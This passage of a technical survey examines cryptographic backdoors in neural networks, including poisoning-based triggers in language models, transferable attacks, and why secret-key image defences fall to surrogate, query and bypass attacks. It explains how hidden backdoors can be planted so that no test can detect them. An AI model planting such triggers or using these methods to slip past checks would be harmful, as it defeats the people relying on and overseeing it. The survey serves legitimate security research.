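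The trainer plants a vector z for which Az is very close to zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, so the network treats two clearly different inputs as nearly identical, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

With n = 100,000 and m = 1,000, and ignoring logarithmic factors, no test could correctly tell a backdoored network from an honest one more than about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The outputs for the trainer's colliding inputs would be closer together than those for anyone else's, by a factor of about 10²⁶ divided by a measure of how much the later layers distort distances. The proof relies on the difficulty of lattice problems similar to those used in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

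Such close collisions exist in honest networks of this type too, but no efficient algorithm can find them. A fairly natural network layer can therefore have a form of robustness that rests on a cryptographic assumption. This robustness protects against collisions but not against the small label-changing perturbations that the keyed image defences are meant to stop.

Whether a secret trigger rule can be cryptographically hard to learn depends on how it is planted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. A training procedure that plants a rule this way has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so it can't be cryptographically hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, a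 rule based on one secret position became easier to recover as the attack became more successful. When learning the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance. The result assumes that the defender can obtain enough triggered examples, which may be difficult if they are rare. It also doesn't apply to trainers who control the random numbers or write the weights directly, as in the constructions above.

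### Attacks that work against every defender

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) connects hardness for attackers and defenders in one framework. The attacker may send any inputs, however different from an original, as long as the defender can't distinguish them from normal data. The defender may flag suspicious inputs. A "transferable attack" must fool every defender with given computing resources, rather than one particular target.

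The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that proves who trained a model and that others can't remove. The proof treats the conflict as a game between all programs of limited size and considers both sides' best strategies.

Głuch and colleagues show that transferable attacks exist by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The task is to decide which side of a hidden line a point on a circle is on, and half of the points are encrypted. The attacker estimates the line, picks points close to it and encrypts them. The defender is most likely to be wrong about these points but can't tell that they are unusual.

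If the allowed error on normal data is 1%, a defender with limited resources has an error of at least about 0.1% in the paper's proof sketch, all of it near the line. On the attacker's encrypted points, the error rises to about 10%. Only half of the attacker's inputs are encrypted, to match normal data, so the overall error is about 5%. The attack is therefore guaranteed to work against every such defender, but it doesn't make the classifier useless.

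This kind of attack also requires computational hardness. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack yields two very different collections of data that no program of a given size can distinguish. Such pairs are normally equivalent to pseudorandom generators, although the equivalence may not carry over to this setting. By contrast, defences against all attackers exist for tasks whose possible labellings have a low VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a class of functions can fit.

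Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss removed the watermark from the list in the 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which they first posted in 2025. They show that every sufficiently learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, if the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. They also construct a transferable attack using only public-key encryption.

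The guarantees are weak, however. With one of the paper's choices of constants, a defence may get up to 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong. It may get more wrong if the rate at which it flags them differs by 0.005 percentage points from the rate at which it flags normal data, and detecting such a difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs. The theorem also doesn't determine which case applies to image classification or provide a practical defence.

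Tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, can lack both a transferable attack and a defence with a fixed published model. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task for the case where the winning side's advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed by doing extra computation after seeing each input. The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic assumptions.

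### Where the assumptions stand

No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not by itself rule them out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* solves 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, faster than the hypothesis allowed, but a 2^o(n) running time can still grow much faster than any polynomial. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some cryptographic algorithms now in use, but none in the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely mainly on lattice problems related to those behind the white-box backdoors.

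## Why a key that is hard to guess does not make a classifier hard to fool

The table compares the main defences under the most damaging reported attack in which the attacker was not given the key at the start. The CIFAR-10 tests allowed changes of up to 8/255 unless a row gives another budget. Figures marked "about" are clean accuracy multiplied by the share of images on which the attack failed.

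| Defence and test | What is secret | Size of the secret | What the attacker held | Best reported attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, Imagenette, 16/255 | The random draw for each image | 3.6 million orders, times the parameters | Weights and code | PGD averaged over draws | 25.2% |
| Whole-image permutation, CIFAR-10 | The order of the pixels | 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ | Class scores | SPSA, a query attack | about 0.2% |
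| Key-based diversified aggregation, nine networks, CIFAR-10, no fixed budget | Signs of DCT coefficients | 2²⁵⁶ per network | An undefended network | C&W transfer | 77.0% |
| Bit flipping, 4-by-4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | Which values to flip | 2⁴⁵ | Weights | Key search by swapping, then PGD | about 20% |
| Pixel shuffling, 4-by-4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | The order of 48 values | 2²⁰³ | Weights | PBA | 0.0% |
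| LINAC, CIFAR-10 | A random seed | 2⁶⁴ | Weights | PBA | 35.3% |
| Five encrypted patch embeddings, ImageNet, 4/255 | Shuffles, embeddings and heads | 2⁸⁵¹ and 880,000 weights per key | The public backbone | EOT over guessed keys | about 61% |
| Random ensemble of four keyed transformers, CIFAR-10 | Four shuffles and the choice of outputs | 2⁶²⁵⁹ per shuffle, five choices | Class scores | AutoAttack, without repeated queries | 76.3% |
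| AI-Guardian, MNIST, 0.25 | Trigger and label order | 2⁷⁸⁴ for the mask alone | Weights and class scores | Recovery of the secrets, then PGD | 0.0% |
| Prime rounding, small images | One bit per colour value | 2³⁰⁷² on CIFAR-10 | Everything else | Averaging over guessed bits | 84% to 90% detection accuracy |
| One AES round, Gmail file types, 50 bytes | AES key and weights | At least 2¹²⁸ for the key | 512 models with guessed keys | Transfer | 80% |

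The size of the secret barely predicts how much accuracy a defence keeps under attack. Whole-image permutation has the largest single key in the table and keeps almost no accuracy, while LINAC keeps 35.3% with a 64-bit seed. The attacker's access to the target model is a better predictor. Excluding the prime-rounding detector, four defences kept more than 60% accuracy. In three of those tests, the attacker had neither the target's weights nor its outputs. In the fourth test, which used the random ensemble, the outputs were noisy and the attacker didn't average them.

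### Hiding a message and protecting a decision

When Taran and colleagues introduced keys to this field in 2018, they criticised earlier defences for completely neglecting cryptography. But the part of cryptography they borrowed solves a different problem. A cipher has to hide everything about a message except perhaps its length. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that an attacker wins the standard test by telling hidden data apart from irrelevant data, even without recovering any of it.

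Someone attacking a classifier wants a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and has no interest in the key itself. Encryption alone does not prevent this kind of tampering. Suppose a bank encrypts the order "PAY 100" by XORing it with secret random bits that it never uses again. Nobody can read the encrypted order without those bits. But the digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit in the usual character code, so anyone who flips that bit in the encrypted order changes 100 to 900 without learning anything about the key.

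Cryptographers prevent this with a separate authentication tag, which the sender computes from the original message. The signed inputs of Garg and colleagues work the same way, but keyed image transformations have no such tag.

The attacker also has far more acceptable answers than someone searching for the key, who must find the one correct order of the 48 values in a block. If each colour value can change by at most 8/255, the attacker can choose from up to about 2¹²⁵⁵⁷ versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph and needs only one that the classifier gets wrong.

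Cryptographers and machine learning researchers also judge success differently. A cipher counts as broken if an attacker has any noticeable advantage over guessing. Nasr and colleagues report a 20% attack success rate against one round of AES as a good result for the defence, which it is for their purpose. But if each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 different malicious files would have a 98.8% chance of getting at least one misclassified.

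### What a network can learn from encrypted images

A stronger cipher would hide more of the image from the attacker, but also from the classifier. The sealed-box game used earlier to define a pseudorandom permutation makes this precise.

Suppose the owner encrypts each whole image as a single block with a pseudorandom permutation, then trains a network on the encrypted images and their labels. Write p for the share of images in the commonest class, so that always answering with that class is right with probability p. Suppose that some efficient training method does better and reaches an accuracy of p + γ on new encrypted images. A player could then use it on a box that contains either the cipher or a permutation chosen at random:

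1. Draw labelled images at random, discard any duplicates, and set one image aside.
2. Submit the others to the box and train a network on the outputs and labels.
3. Submit the remaining image and let the network classify the output.
4. Answer "cipher" if the network is right and "random" if it is wrong.

If the box contains the cipher, the network is right with probability p + γ. If it contains a random permutation, the last output is equally likely to be any string that the box has not yet produced, whichever image the player submitted. The network's answer then has no connection with that image, so it is right with probability at most p. Therefore

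P("cipher" when it is the cipher) − P("cipher" when it is random) ≥ γ.

No efficient player has a noticeable advantage against a pseudorandom permutation, so γ must be negligible. This means no efficient method can learn to classify the encrypted images noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

On CIFAR-10, where p is 10%, even 12% accuracy would show that the cipher leaks information about the image, because a network that was only guessing would score 10%, give or take about 0.3 points, over 10,000 test images. The player would need to train only one network, which takes far less computation than searching through 2¹²⁸ keys. Keyed classifiers with more than 90% clean accuracy score far above chance, so their transformations must leave a great deal of structure in the image.

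The classifier's owner knows the key and could build decryption into the network. That would restore full accuracy, but it would also decrypt the attacker's changes and pass them to an ordinary classifier.

The proof doesn't show that every learnable transformation leads to a fragile classifier. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an encoding that replaces each image with its correct label, which is easy to learn from and hides everything else about the image. But anyone who could compute this encoding reliably, including on altered images, would already have a robust classifier and wouldn't need the defence.

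They also prove that, for any encoding, if a learner can do even slightly better than chance on a balanced two-class task and on the same task with the labels swapped, someone can tell apart two encoded training sets that differ in one image. Their advantage is at least about 1/(3n) for n images. For 50,000 images that is about one in 150,000, which is tiny but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

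The leak becomes much larger when the same encodings support many tasks. Suppose networks can learn from them whether a picture shows an animal, whether it was taken outdoors, and many other unrelated facts about it. Someone can then combine the answers to work out which of two images an encoding came from.

### Small blocks and reused keys

Practical designs stay learnable because they scramble small blocks and use the same key every time. If they encrypted each block with a strong cipher instead, the argument above would apply to the blocks, and a network could learn which blocks were identical but nothing else about their contents. That would be enough to recognise the fixed opening of a PNG file, but it would help little with photographs, where two blocks rarely match exactly.

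Pixel shuffling leaves much more structure intact. Kiya and colleagues point out that moving blocks, rotating them or turning them into negatives preserves the distance between any two images. They trained a support vector machine on half of a set of 2,432 photographs of 38 people's faces and tested it on the rest. It recognised the people just as well from the scrambled images as from the plain ones.

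For private learning that is an advantage, but it would make the key worthless as a defence. Their version of the support vector machine uses only the distances between images, and training has a single best solution. If every distance is the same with and without the key, so is the trained classifier:

f_keyed(Px) = f_plain(x) for every image x.

An attacker with the training images could train a perfect surrogate on the unscrambled versions. The match is less exact for neural networks, because their training depends on random starting weights and, in convolutional networks, on which pixels are neighbours. A distance-preserving key can make a difference only through these two factors.

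The defence also gives up some security by reusing its key. Well-designed encryption normally mixes a fresh random value into each message, so the same message looks different every time. For private image sharing, Kiya and colleagues recommend a different key for each image, to protect against someone who has seen both an image and its scrambled version. The adversarial defence can't use a different key for each image because the network has to learn one particular scrambling.

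Even a fresh key for every image may not resolve the conflict, as a similar failure in privacy research showed. InstaHide, a method for training on private images without revealing them, blends two private images with several public ones and flips the sign of each pixel at random, making new random choices for every encoding. In *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) report 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. They had conjectured that extracting a private image would take about Nᵏ⁻² steps, where k is the number of images in each blend and N the number of public images. With k = 6 and a million public images, this is 10²⁴. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed all 100 private images in the designers' challenge from 5,000 encodings, in under an hour once they had trained the necessary network.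 They took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips. They then used the network to predict, with 91% accuracy, whether two encodings shared a private image, grouped the encodings, and solved for the originals. InstaHide's designers concede that learning from encrypted data "flies against classic security notions in cryptography", but had hoped that their method would hide enough of the remaining information. They object that the attack would take more than 2,000 GPU-hours on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

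### What the weights and the answers reveal

Training copies information about the key into the weights, and both the swap-based key search and parametric bypass approximation (PBA) exploit this information. An attacker with the weights and some labelled images is in much the same position as one who has a message and its encrypted version, which in principle is often enough to identify a cipher's key. AES remains secure in that situation because, unlike with these transformations, an attacker cannot tell when a guess is nearly right.

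Kiya and colleagues' tests with wrong keys also help explain why early attacks with guessed keys looked so weak. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models.

| Transformation, 4-by-4 blocks | Correct key | Average wrong key | No scrambling at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 92.58% | 20.15% | 27.77% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 12.50% | 12.17% |
| FFX | 92.29% | 18.45% | 37.06% |

For shuffling and FFX, the network recognises an unscrambled image more often than one scrambled with the wrong key, and PGD on CIFAR-10 did better by ignoring the defence than by guessing a key. For bit flipping, both comparisons go the other way. With only three cases, this could be a coincidence, but the likely explanation is that a wrong key destroys information the attacker could have used, which can make guessing a key worse than ignoring the defence.

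The classifier's answers leak information too. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits and the shuffling key contains 203, so 62 labels might in theory be enough to identify the key, although no known attack works with nearly so few. Class scores carry far more information, and 785 queries were enough to recover AI-Guardian's 784-pixel mask.

Kiya and colleagues argue that their image encryption can avoid attacks with chosen inputs because it isn't public-key cryptography and its owner never discloses the keys. Modern secret-key ciphers are held to a higher standard, since the player in the sealed-box game may choose every input. People who upload pictures to a keyed classifier also choose its inputs, although they see only its answers, not the scrambled images.

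### What the number of keys measures

Increasing the number of possible keys makes one attack harder, which is trying them all. That attack worked against the cipher DES, which had 56-bit keys. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, recalls that the first machine to break DES cost $250,000 and needed a few days per key. A longer key would have stopped that machine, but it would have done nothing against the attacks in the opening table, none of which tried more than a tiny fraction of the keys.

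The image encryption from which pixel shuffling descends can also be broken without guessing the key. Cutting a 1,024-by-768 photograph into 16-by-16 blocks, then moving, rotating, inverting and recolouring them, allows about 2⁵¹³⁹³ keys. Researchers nevertheless developed programs that reassemble such pictures like jigsaw puzzles, by matching colours. Kiya and colleagues report that reassembly is harder with smaller blocks, which also increase the number of keys, and with distortion from compression, even though distortion adds no keys.

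A cryptographic scheme such as RSA has a security parameter, a number that its user can raise to make attacks much harder. Carlini notes that InstaHide had no such parameter. In pixel shuffling, the block size resembles one. Raising it from 4 to 16 multiplies the number of keys by 2⁶⁰⁵⁶, but in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests it made shuffling much less accurate and bit flipping almost useless. Adding AES rounds to Google's defence also lowers accuracy.

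### Confidence without a proof

None of the practical designs has a reduction, which is a proof that fooling the classifier would break some cipher. PBA nearly rules out a reduction for pixel shuffling. The attack would work just as well on a truly random permutation, so its success reveals no weakness in the generator that produced the permutation. One round of AES isn't secure as a cipher, so it can't serve as the basis for a reduction. Rusu and colleagues conclude that using cryptographic principles in a design is not enough to prevent efficient attacks.

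In fairness, nobody has proved AES secure either. Trust in it also rests on the failure of the attacks that people have tried. Carlini, who has attacked both kinds of system, explains why this failure means more for a cipher:

- Cryptographers state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, so that anyone can show the claim to be false. He argues that the InstaHide paper never defined the privacy it claimed.
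- They keep ciphers such as AES as simple as they can, to make analysis easy. InstaHide's sign flips made the images look encrypted but hid no more than taking absolute values would have.
- When DES and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 showed weaknesses, cryptographers began designing replacements. After the attack on InstaHide, one of its designers replied that it was never meant to be a "mission-critical encryption like RSA".

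Cryptographers also measure how far a cipher is from failing by attacking weakened versions of it. For example, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses an improved attack on AES that works only on a version with fewer rounds, and the number of rounds between that version and the full cipher is known. For a keyed classifier, nobody knows how far the best published attack is from the best possible one.

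A defence that survives its designers' own elaborate attacks may still fall to simpler ones, and the history of other defences suggests that this happens often. When Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences in 2020, their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Most of the work was finding the one or two components that mattered and choosing a loss function that accurately measured success.

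Evaluation is getting harder, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They describe small changes to images as a "toy" problem, with a clear goal, a fixed budget and an easy measure of success. After a decade of work it remains largely unsolved, and many tests of defences still lack rigour. They expect even less progress on language models, where researchers can't agree on what counts as a successful attack. They also warn that complex and secretive defences prevent outsiders from testing them properly. (A guarantee can cause trouble of its own. Cullen and colleagues point out that publishing a certified radius tells an attacker where not to look.)

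Researchers can test a defence without knowing its secret key by drawing their own keys for the same design. Secret weights make testing harder if nobody else can train a comparable model. Nasr and colleagues say they are releasing the code for Google's defence but not the training data, and will share their attack code only with universities that ask for it. An outside team would have to gather a large collection of files before it could repeat the test.

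### What secrecy can still achieve

Designers of keyed defences can answer that most security measures don't have to be unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues observe that very few real attackers are known to have used gradient attacks to cause harm, usually because something else was easier. They compare the secrets in a defence like Gmail's to both cipher keys and address space layout randomisation, which loads a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory. The second comparison is probably better. Operating systems use this randomisation because it makes many attacks harder, even though an attacker who learns a single address can sometimes work out the rest.

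The AES result is the best evidence that a keyed transformation can make an attack take more work. LINAC is less reassuring. Attacking it from 23 surrogate models took about a hundred times as much computation as a standard evaluation, but PBA then did slightly better with a single small layer. Carlini and colleagues warn against basing security on the hope that nobody will find a faster attack. Once PBA's layer is ready, the attacker can also use it on every image, so the work per image falls as they attack more images.

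Keeping the weights secret helps more consistently than keeping the key secret. PBA requires the weights, and transfer attacks made without them did little against the fully fine-tuned keyed transformers. Part of that protection doesn't come from the key, since the Geneva group's C&W examples mostly failed to fool even a second undefended network. Weights are easier to keep secret on a company's servers than on a customer's phone.

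The main argument for limiting queries is that keyed classifiers do badly without a limit. Square Attack almost always succeeded against pixel shuffling when it had 2,000 queries per image. A service that allowed only 50 would presumably do much better, but the studies of keyed defences don't report such a test. Withholding the class scores should also help, because the most effective query attacks on these defences used them. Neither measure needs a key, but they don't stop an attacker who computes the whole perturbation on a surrogate model and submits the perturbed image once.

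Replacing keys limits how far a successful attack can spread. *Sitatapatra (2019)* builds keys into a network's layers as polynomial functions. It acknowledges that, unlike with a cipher, someone who can observe the system's inputs and outputs can still construct adversarial examples, but these should not work on a system with another key. The paper suggests that manufacturers train their devices in several dozen families, as some makers of pay-television smartcards did, so that one successful attack doesn't work on all of them. *The Taboo Trap (2018)*, which looks for adversarial examples in a network's internal activations, proposes changing the key when attackers adapt.

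The fully fine-tuned transformers support this idea, because adversarial examples made with one key mostly failed on a model with a different key. The LoRA versions show that the idea can fail completely, presumably when the networks learn to ignore their keys. A new key also doesn't help against an attacker who never used the old one. Tanaka and colleagues, for instance, fooled a shuffling model with adversarial examples from an undefended network. They could have made the same examples even if the model's owner had changed the key every day.
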